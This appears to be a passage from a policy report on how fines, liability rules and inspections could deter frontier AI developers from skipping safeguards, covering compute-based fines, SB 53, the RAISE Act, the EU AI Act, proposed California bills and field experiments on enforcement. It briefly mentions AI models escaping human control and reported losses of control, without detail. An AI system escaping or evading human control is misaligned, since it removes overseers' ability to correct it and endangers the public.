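The most basic objection is that compute measures neither the harm from a breach nor the developer's gain. In the running example, a fine based on harm would be $2 billion and a fine based on gain $800 million, while SB 1047 allowed $100 million. Two models that cost the same to train may also differ enormously in how dangerous they are. A small model specialized in biology might help someone make a weapon, as Newsom feared, but if it cost $5 million to train, a 10% fine would be only $500,000. (SB 1047 would not have covered it at all.)

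Defenders can reply that the formula sets only a maximum, which must be high enough for the worst breaches but doesn't have to match the gain from every one. A court can impose less for a minor breach. This is a good argument for a cap of 100% or more but a poor one for 10%, which is too low for many serious breaches. Small but dangerous models need a cap calculated on a different base, and the British proposal suggested that this might be a share of the company's total revenue.

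But because the formula sets only a maximum, developers may expect to pay much less. SB 1047 set no minimum fine, and its clause gave courts no method for choosing a sum below the cap. If courts typically imposed half of the maximum, the expected first fine in the running example would fall to $12.5 million, and the cap would have to be 160% of the compute cost to deter. The legislature could also set a minimum share, though this would be harsh on a company that made an honest mistake. A published schedule, with higher shares for deliberate or concealed breaches, would make fines easier to predict without forcing courts to treat all breaches alike.

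Developers might also respond by training smaller models instead of taking more care, which could either raise or lower the chance of a disaster in Jensen and colleagues' model. A fine of 10% of computing cost barely raises the price of compute, but an 80% fine with a one-in-four chance of being imposed acts like a 20% price rise for a developer that intends to break the rule anyway.

A fine set as a share of computing cost gives a developer that can avoid it by complying no reason to cut its compute, unless the developer fears being fined wrongly. If the chance of a wrongful fine were 5%, the fine needed to deter violations in the running example would rise to 100% of computing cost, and a compliant developer would still expect to pay 5 cents per dollar of compute. Clear rules and careful courts are therefore quite valuable when the penalty is large and uncertain, because without them a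 heavy fine acts partly as a tax on large models, including the safest ones.

### What counts as compute

The later RAISE bill defined compute cost as the cost of a model's "final training run". Before that run, developers use a great deal of compute to test ideas on smaller models, train versions they abandon partway through and generate data for later models. If a developer spends $1 billion on the final run and $2 billion on this earlier work, a fine of 10% of the final run's cost is only 3.3% of the total.

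If a fine is based only on the cost of the final training run, a legislature could compensate by setting a higher percentage. When the final run makes up a third of a developer's total computing cost, a 30% fine on that run equals a 10% fine on the total. But that share differs between developers, and they can reduce it by moving work out of the final run.

Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything a developer spends on the technical work of producing a model, including discarded versions and any larger model whose outputs were used to train it. Training on a more capable model's outputs, known as distillation, is often much cheaper than reaching the same ability from scratch. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to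 train V3. A fine of 10% of the reported figure would have been under $600,000.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a narrower count that would leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from regulators. But they want to exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing whether it threatens national security, so that the count doesn't penalize safety work.

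To keep developers from relabeling other work as safety work, Casper and colleagues would require an itemized report that outsiders can audit, with a justification for each exclusion and estimate. They concede that some gray areas will remain, such as basic research that may contribute to several models at once.

Even a complete count of training compute would miss some ways of making a model more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model, through distillation or similar methods, can cut the training compute needed by a factor of up to about 10. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again can save 20% to 76%. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for inference, which means running the trained model, typically gives the same ability with about a hundredth of the training compute. A developer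 that took full advantage of extra inference could in principle match a $1 billion model with a $10 million one, and the maximum first fine would drop from $100 million to $1 million. But each answer would cost far more to produce, so this makes sense only for a model with few users or very valuable tasks.

Both papers concern thresholds that decide which models a law covers, and developers have less reason to evade a fine set as a percentage of compute cost. A developer near a threshold may escape every duty in the law by reducing its compute slightly, whereas under a percentage fine, each dollar it removes from the count lowers its expected fine only a little. Suppose a developer found a way to report $100 million of compute instead of $1 billion. With a fine of 10% and a one-in-four chance of being fined, its expected fine would drop by $22.5 million, which may not justify redesigning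 how it trains its models. With a fine of 80%, the drop would be $180 million. A percentage high enough to deter therefore needs much stricter accounting rules than those in SB 1047.

Some developers will distill models or move work to inference simply because it is cheaper, and this will also lower their fines. The British proposal addresses part of the problem by basing the cap on the company's largest model. A developer that trained a $1 billion teacher and released only a $100 million student would still face a cap of $1 billion. The proposal would not help if the developer had distilled someone else's model or had relied on inference from the start.

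### Fixed sums and shares of revenue

Many laws set fines as fixed sums or as a share of a company's revenue. The table compares these with fines tied to computing cost for three developers that have each trained a $1 billion model and could each save $200 million by skipping the safeguard. It shows the expected fine, assuming a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum. A fine deters only if the expected fine is above $200 million. The 3% revenue share is illustrative.

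| Maximum fine | No revenue | Revenue of $10 billion | Revenue of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $30 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 10% of compute cost | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| 30% of compute cost | $75 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| 100% of compute cost | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million |
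| 3% of revenue | Nothing | $75 million | $2.25 billion |

The fixed sums in the table are far too small to deter this breach, although one of more than $800 million would deter all three developers. Fixed sums are better suited to paperwork breaches. A $10 million fine deters a breach that saves less than $2.5 million, such as failing to file a report, and nobody has to calculate the cost of a training run to impose it.

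A share of revenue has the practical advantage that large companies already publish audited accounts. It also reflects what a company earns from using its models, which training compute doesn't measure. But last year's revenue is a poor measure of a startup that is about to release its first product, and in this example a 3% fine deters only companies with revenue above about $26.7 billion. The company with $300 billion in revenue could owe $9 billion for a breach that saved it $200 million. The regulator could impose less, but that company's maximum fine would depend mostly on businesses unrelated to frontier AI.

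A legislature can use more than one base. If the maximum were the larger of 100% of the compute cost of the company's biggest model and 3% of its revenue, the expected fine would be above $200 million for all three developers. But the startup might struggle to pay $1 billion, and a court might hesitate to impose that fine on a company whose model had not yet hurt anyone, as Becker's warning about extreme punishments suggests. If that reluctance lowered p from 25% to 15%, the expected fine would be $150 million and the startup would skip the safeguard.

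## Penalties in current AI laws and bills

California and New York cap fines on frontier developers at fixed sums, while the European Union caps them at a share of revenue. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* covers the two American laws. The European terms below come from the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Maximum fine | What triggers it | Who enforces it | How violations count | Applies |
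|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow one's own safety framework | State attorney general | Per violation, depending on severity | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Breaking largely the same duties | State attorney general | Lower maximum for the first violation, higher for any later one | From January 1, 2027 |
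| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger | Breaking the duties on general-purpose models, or refusing officials information or access | European Commission | No fixed unit, but gravity and duration affect the sum | Since August 2, 2026 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

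### California fines broken promises

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law's fines apply only to large frontier developers, which train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on their models but are not subject to these fines.

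A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law lets the developer decide most of the framework's content and, as Gluck notes, does not explicitly require any particular test. So a developer that never promised to install the running example's $200 million safeguard could skip it without violating its framework.

If the developer promised the safeguard and secretly skipped it, its expected fine would be $250,000, given the usual one-in-four chance of a $1 million fine. The state would have to prove more than 800 separate violations for the maximum fine to deter the developer. But the developer can lawfully drop the safeguard from its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine then only has to be large enough to make the developer announce the change instead of hiding it.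 A $1 million fine may be too small even for that. If an announcement would cost the developer more than $250,000 in lost customers and staff, it would do better to keep quiet, unless it also feared a scandal if the truth came out.

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine when a developer violates its safety framework, without showing harm or imminent danger. If courts had read "imminent risk" narrowly, SB 1047's $100 million fine would have had an expected value of only $1.25 million. SB 53's maximum fine is just $1 million, but its expected value is $250,000, a fifth of SB 1047's.

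*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. AEI defends the emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Small fines are easier to accept on this view, since publication may provide some of the deterrence that a fine otherwise would. In a negligence suit, for instance, a jury might treat a developer's failure to follow its published framework as evidence of carelessness, and the damages could far exceed $1 million. That risk also gives developers a reason to promise as little as they can.

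### Why New York's fines fell

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing its law, SB 53, affect AI governance elsewhere. New York had already followed California's lead in writing its own law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that cut its maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature had passed and brought the text closer to SB 53. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act and called for federal legislation.

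Common duties save companies trouble, since they can write one framework for both states, but it is less clear why the fines had to match. A developer that obeys both laws pays neither fine, so a higher maximum in New York would have added little to the cost of complying. The better argument for low fines is that officials may punish an honest mistake, which is a real danger when the rules are vague. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" certain risks, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe how it "handles" them. Gluck is unsure whether the difference has any practical effect.

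New York kept some terms that are stricter than California's. Its developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. In both states the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York also requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services, disclose their owners and share the cost of running the program. The department can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for filing false information. That comes to only $365,000 a year, but filing takes little effort, and the department can easily see who hasn't done it. Because the chance of being caught, p, is close to one, this fine may well deter better than the $3 million one.

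Under Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses, the developer in the earlier example could have saved $5 billion by hiding one, so a $3 million fine would not have changed its decision. The RAISE Act itself gives victims no right to sue, so they would have to rely on ordinary tort law, and they may not know they have grounds to sue.

### The European share of revenue

The EU's AI Act regulates more of a developer's conduct. A company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must test the model, assess and mitigate its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. In the running example, the Commission could argue that a developer without the safeguard had failed to mitigate a serious risk, even if the developer had never promised to install it.

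These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but the proposal did not move the date for these fines. (The Act's better-known maximum of 7% of revenue is for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation.)

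The €15 million alternative exceeds the revenue-based maximum for any company with revenue below €500 million, so even a startup with no sales has something to lose. But for such a startup, a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine means an expected fine of less than €4 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of the safeguard. Large companies have much more to lose under the Act. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, which is 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

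The Commission must prove that the breach was intentional or negligent, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the company has made under a code of practice. A developer can therefore expect to pay less than 3% for many breaches, but it cannot escape the duty by rewriting its own framework.

### California's second attempt

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced a new set of AI bills for the 2027 session. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, formally sponsors AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker.

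AB 1 would amend SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), an official summary, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, even the break-in at Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for a report. SB 53 defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Much of what the public knows about the past year's incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

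The bill would widen the definition to include last summer's losses of control and shorten the deadline for reports to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The threshold for a frontier model would fall to 10^25 calculations. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, including well-funded startups with no revenue.

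Large developers would also have to accept state-assigned evaluators working inside the company. This would raise p, the chance that the state discovers a breach. But even if discovery were certain, the developer in the running example would still make a net gain of $199 million by breaking its promise if the fine stayed at SB 53's $1 million. The bill's emergency orders could have more effect, because an order that took a model offline would also stop the revenue from it. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue these orders to contain a critical safety incident.

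SB 27 is meant to slow AI development itself. Very large developers could use only a limited share of their compute for frontier research and development, and would have to wait before using a new model to speed up that research. Both restrictions would begin on April 1, 2027, but the bill leaves the share and the length of the wait blank. A developer counts as very large if it has trained a model using more than 10^25 calculations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year.

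The attorney general could seek a court order against anyone who breaks these rules, along with a fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation and each day. The bill contains no criminal penalties. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill does not yet specify the percentage, and they worry that the penalties might be too weak. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

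The missing percentage matters a great deal. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue commits one violation that lasts 90 days and has a one in four chance of paying the maximum penalty.

| Share of revenue in the bill | Maximum fine per day | Maximum for 90 days | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to exceed $1 million | $1 million | $90 million | $22.5 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $900 million | $225 million |
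| 1% | $100 million | $9 billion | $2.25 billion |

A fine based on a 0.1% share would be just enough to deter a breach that saved $200 million. But SB 27 restricts the research that labs race to finish, so the gain from a breach could be much larger. By Gan's figures, a month's lead in a race for a $100 billion prize is worth about $1.7 billion. Of the fines in the table, only the one based on 1% would exceed that. A daily fine also stops adding deterrence once the total exceeds what the company could pay. At 1% a day, the fine for a year-long breach would be 3.65 times the developer's annual revenue.

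The chance of a fine may also be lower than one in four. Developers would have to report how they divide their compute, but Lifland and colleagues point out that independent verification of those reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the regulator could not audit the reports itself. If the chance of a fine were one in twenty, the expected cost of the $9 billion fine would be $450 million, and a developer that could gain a month's lead would take the risk. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its compute, so some could exceed the intended limit without violating the limit as written.

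A larger loophole is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10^25 calculations. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that size can probably already outperform the older, larger models that developers would have to use during a waiting period of several months. A developer could legally move its research to such models without risking a fine. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They believe that if the bill worked well, it might provide "quite optimistically, a year or so" for safety research and a more durable slowdown.

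Becker argues for the bill on the grounds that competition prevents companies from acting alone. "It's just moving too fast," he said, as quoted in White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, said that companies largely neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind". This reasoning supports a rule that binds every lab at once, but a fine that only some labs could afford would bind them unequally.

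Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both bills and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would support them too, though these are personal views and don't commit either company. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, liked AB 1 but had doubts about limiting the fraction of compute that goes to research. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, though he says that a year earlier he would have feared that officials would apply a bill like SB 27 badly or too aggressively.

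### Strict liability for frontier AI

These laws fine developers that break a rule, while strict liability would make a developer pay for harm it caused even if it had broken none. American courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, which older cases call "ultrahazardous". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

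Weil's comparison with tigers and dynamite concerns the first condition. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, some danger remains however careful its developer is. But the incidents so far are ambiguous evidence for this. Bonta has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, claiming, according to White, that the company failed to secure and monitor its models adequately during testing. If Bonta is right, the break-in resulted from a lack of reasonable care, and negligence law may be enough to deal with it. Adler's complaint that companies skip basic precautions also suggests that negligence law may be enough. The break-in also did no obvious physical harm, so the doctrine might not cover it anyway.

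Whether the second condition is met depends largely on how a court defines the activity. A court that focused on training could find it met, because very few companies train frontier models. It probably wouldn't if it focused on the everyday use of chatbots, which is as common as driving.

Sacks, the former White House adviser, prefers to rely on product liability, which is less strict than its reputation. If a product leaves the factory different from its intended design, such as a bottle with a crack, the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. When a victim claims the design itself was unsafe, many courts require proof that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which is close to proving negligence. With a frontier model, the victim might have to show that a known method of training or monitoring would have prevented the harm. Courts are still deciding when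 AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let victims and governments sue in federal court. The same month, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing program with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that deployed an advanced system without taking part. A 90-day violation would bring a fine of at least $90 million, which would be the maximum under SB 27's fixed amount.

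Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed nearly the opposite that June. Her RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if the developers published information about their models. Professionals would still be responsible for using the tools carefully. This is sensible where a doctor can recognize a bad answer, but it doesn't help a third party harmed by an AI agent that no professional was supervising. The Trump administration has since refused to give the labs a general liability shield, at least in Bessent's words, and White says Congress seems unable to compromise on AI safety rules.

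State legislators may therefore act first. The California bills of December 2026 include one on developer liability, according to White. *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), from the little-known local outlet Focal News, reports that the package would also make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. But criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and a model may escape because of an error that nobody noticed. If prosecutors had to prove that executives knew of the danger, the threat of prison could also discourage executives from looking for it.

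Strict liability is hardest to apply to open models. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot monitor how people use it or repair every copy. Critics fear that developers would stop releasing such models. Supporters can answer that a developer who cannot recall a dangerous model has more reason to be careful before releasing it. Both may be right, because if courts can't readily tell which model, or which modification of it, caused the harm, strict liability discourages harmless releases along with dangerous ones.

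The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims must normally prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

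The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people sue over careless conduct by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the carelessness had caused the harm. It would not have imposed strict liability. The Product Liability Directive remains, but it is narrower in that it compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover its own losses.

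## Experiments with fines, inspections and liability rules

Nobody has assigned penalties to AI developers at random, but researchers have done so with students, parents, factories and workplaces. Comparisons without random assignment are misleading because safety inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad spell, whether or not an inspector comes. If researchers assign inspections or fines at random, the groups with and without them should otherwise be alike on average, so a large enough difference afterwards is probably due to the policy.

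### Taking care in the laboratory

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, tested whether people take more precautions when they are liable for accidents. In up to ten rounds, 180 students in Jena, Germany, chose whether to spend about 17 euro cents to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would wipe out another student's money. Some students faced no liability, some faced strict liability, and some faced a negligence rule under which anyone who had paid for the precaution owed nothing.

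Students took the precaution 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. Liability thus increased care by 16 to 20 percentage points, and the difference between the two liability rules could be due to chance. The theory predicts an increase of 100 points, because a purely selfish player would never pay for the precaution without liability and would always pay under either rule.

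Much of the increase came from selfish players. Without liability, students who considered themselves more selfish took care less often, but this relationship disappeared under liability. If AI developers differ in the same way, liability would most change the behavior of the least scrupulous ones, which are the ones that put competitive pressure on the rest.

The experiment is consistent with Shavell's account of judgment-proof companies, although it may seem to contradict it. In half the sessions, the victim stood to lose 50 units and the student who caused the accident had at most 40, so full compensation was impossible. These students took about as much care as those who could pay in full (64% against 68% under strict liability, and 72% against 69% under negligence). Shavell's formula predicts this because the students always had at least 35 units to lose, and 4% of 35 is 1.4, more than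 the precaution cost. Under strict liability, skipping the precaution would have been profitable only if they had fewer than 25 units to lose.

The developer in the running example is poorer, relative to the harm, than any of these students, and no award of damages could deter it. A later experiment, *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, studied pairs of firms that cause harm together and may be unable to pay their shares of the damages. There, insolvency did lead to too little investment in safety.

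### When the expected penalty is too small

Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, found that a penalty too small or too unlikely to deter anyone under the condition pF > b can still have a large effect. They put 196 people in France and Canada into groups of four, which changed every round. Each player chose between a harmless act that earned 6 units and a harmful one that earned more but cost the other three players 4 units each. The amount earned from the harmful act varied at random. When it was 14 or 16 units, the player earned 8 or 10 more than from the harmless act, which was less than the 12 units the others lost in total.

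Liable players had to pay the full 12 units, either every time or with a probability of one half. The negligence rule made them pay only when the harm was greater than their gain.

| Rule | Expected payment | Chose harm when it gained them 8 | Chose harm when it gained them 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 88% | 97% |
| Negligence, enforced half the time | 6 | 54% | 75% |
| Strict liability, enforced half the time | 6 | 42% | 64% |
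| Negligence, always enforced | 12 | 15% | 15% |
| Strict liability, always enforced | 12 | 10% | 18% |

When enforcement occurred half the time, the harmful act was still profitable, because the expected payment of 6 was less than the gain of 8 or 10. Yet strict liability cut the share of players who chose the harmful act from 88% to 42% when they stood to gain 8. Risk aversion could explain this only if the players were far more cautious than people usually are in such experiments.

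Deffains and colleagues conclude that liability made players care more about one another. In their main estimate, players without liability weighed others' uncompensated losses 28% as heavily as their own. The figure was 37% under negligence and 50% under strict liability. Economists call it "crowding in" when a rule strengthens moral motives like this, and "crowding out" when it weakens them. Part of the effect may have been fear of disapproval, because players could give each other bad marks after each round and a finding of liability identified who had caused harm.

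Players gave these marks to people they believed had caused harm, even if the harm was smaller than the gain or the victims had been compensated. Customers and staff may therefore think less of a developer even if it pays its victims in full, which adds to the deterrent.

Strict liability also discouraged some useful acts. When the harmful act earned a player 14 units and cost the others 12, it increased the group's total earnings. With full enforcement, 94% of players chose it under negligence but only 83% did under strict liability, although they would still have gained after paying compensation. This gives some support to the fear that strict liability would keep worthwhile AI products off the market.

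The experiment varied the chance of paying but not the amount. Deffains and colleagues cite another laboratory experiment, by Eisenberg and Engel in 2014, in which both the certainty and severity of damages affected how people behaved.

### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found crowding out rather than crowding in. They studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with the children whose parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The centers dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

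| Average number of late pickups per center each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Ten centers is a small sample, but the result is hard to dismiss as luck. The six centers with the fine were the six where lateness rose most. If the fine had made no difference, the chance of that would have been 1 in 210.

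The best-known explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. This is the worry that people will treat a sanction as a price. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract had no clause about lateness, so parents might have feared that coming late too often would lead to something serious, such as losing their child's place. Once the fine was introduced, they knew that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini could not choose between the two explanations, because both fit the data, including how lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

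The two explanations suggest different remedies for AI law. If small fines weaken conscience, a legislature should condemn the violation as well as charge for it. If small fines show that the authorities are lenient, it should keep a harsher penalty available, such as an order to withdraw the model. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million could be a problem under either explanation. It is 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion model, whereas the day-care fine was 0.7% of a month's fees. However, a developer can also be sued, so it has less reason than the parents to think the fine is the worst that can happen.

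Attempts to reproduce the day-care effect have had mixed results at best. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described similar situations in an online survey and asked people how they would behave. Respondents said fines would deter them, and their answers showed very little sign that fines crowded out social motives or had any effect after being removed. People may misjudge what they would do, so the survey doesn't overturn the field experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that the day-care result applies generally. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

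The day-care fine also differed from liability in ways that may explain why Deffains and colleagues found crowding in. Their players fully compensated the people they had harmed, whereas the parents paid a small, fixed sum to the center's owner, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing. Neither experiment tested whether these differences matter, but they are some reason to tie penalties to the harm.

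### Random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The true fall could plausibly be from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for their cost.

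The researchers did not have the agency's original list of candidates, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, by industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate", though it found that the inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers counted injuries from insurance claims and not from firms' own safety logs because inspectors often make firms keep better records. A firm can therefore appear more dangerous after an inspection because it records more of its injuries. In the late 1980s, very large factories' reported injury rates more than doubled after the federal agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. A rise in reported AI incidents after a new law takes effect could likewise mean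 that the law is working.

Inspections did no detectable damage to the firms' business. About 4.4% of inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of uninspected firms. But inspections could still have done some damage, since the plausible range for their effect on sales ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

Levine estimated that one inspection saved an employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, mostly by avoiding indirect costs such as lost production. If that is right, many employers had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves, so inspectors may have helped as much by pointing out hazards as by threatening fines. The study measures the effect of the whole visit and can't separate these two effects.

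A larger study of federal inspections suggests a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces entered in a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over roughly four years, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work. The result narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. It is also conservative, because the agency later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) put the reduction at 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection, in the published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They calculate that the agency could have prevented up to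 twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most.

Choosing whom to inspect mattered even more in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with a pollution regulator to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. The extra inspections were also assigned at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of all plants less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a model based on the experiment, that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

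Doubling the number of inspections therefore need not double p for the companies that matter. It may also achieve little if inspectors find only small violations, because the Gujarat regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit. A regulator of frontier AI would have few companies to inspect, but it would still have to decide which models to examine and when. An inspection might reveal little if the developer had already finished its tests and deleted an unsafe version.

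### Who pays the auditor

Inspectors can target the worst offenders only if they know who those are. To identify them, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared the auditors' readings with those of a second team and found that 29% of the audit readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Plants could buy an audit for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

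Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the rules already contained some safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

For two years, the researchers changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, in four ways:

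- The plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors reported more honestly about plants in the new system than about other plants they were auditing at the time, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' readings varied), and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

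This is the best experimental evidence that detection changes what companies do. Both groups faced the same legal penalties, including closure and disconnection from water and electricity, but the chance that the regulator would learn the truth differed between them. However, the researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

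AI developers that hire their own safety auditors, as six companies agreed to do under the White House Accord, have the same conflict of interest as the plants in Gujarat. California's AB 1 would stop developers from choosing their evaluators by having the state assign them, but this is only one of the four changes made in Gujarat. A state could add the others by paying evaluators from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of their tests. The repeat tests would serve much the same purpose as the checks that Bova and colleagues' model requires to catch regulators that miss unsafe conduct.

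An AI test would be harder to repeat than a pollution reading. The second team in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. An AI developer would have to preserve the exact model version the first team tested and give the second team equal access to it. The two teams might also disagree in good faith about what counts as a dangerous ability, so a bonus for accuracy would work best for tests with clear results.

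### Small stakes and rare disasters

Students in Jena could lose less than 7 euros at most, and damages in the Strasbourg sessions of the experiment by Deffains and colleagues were about 30 cents. People may be generous when it costs them so little. Half of the Jena students took precautions without any liability, but that is weak evidence that a company would do the same if it could save $200 million by skipping a safeguard. A company also divides its decisions among managers, lawyers and engineers, some of whom may never see the people they put at risk.

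The field experiments in California and Gujarat are more relevant to AI developers because they involved real businesses with money at stake. But the California firms had only about 34 employees on average, and neither group was competing for a prize worth billions. None of the field experiments compared a large fine with a small one, so they offer no direct evidence on whether a fine of 100% of compute cost would deter much better than one of 10%.

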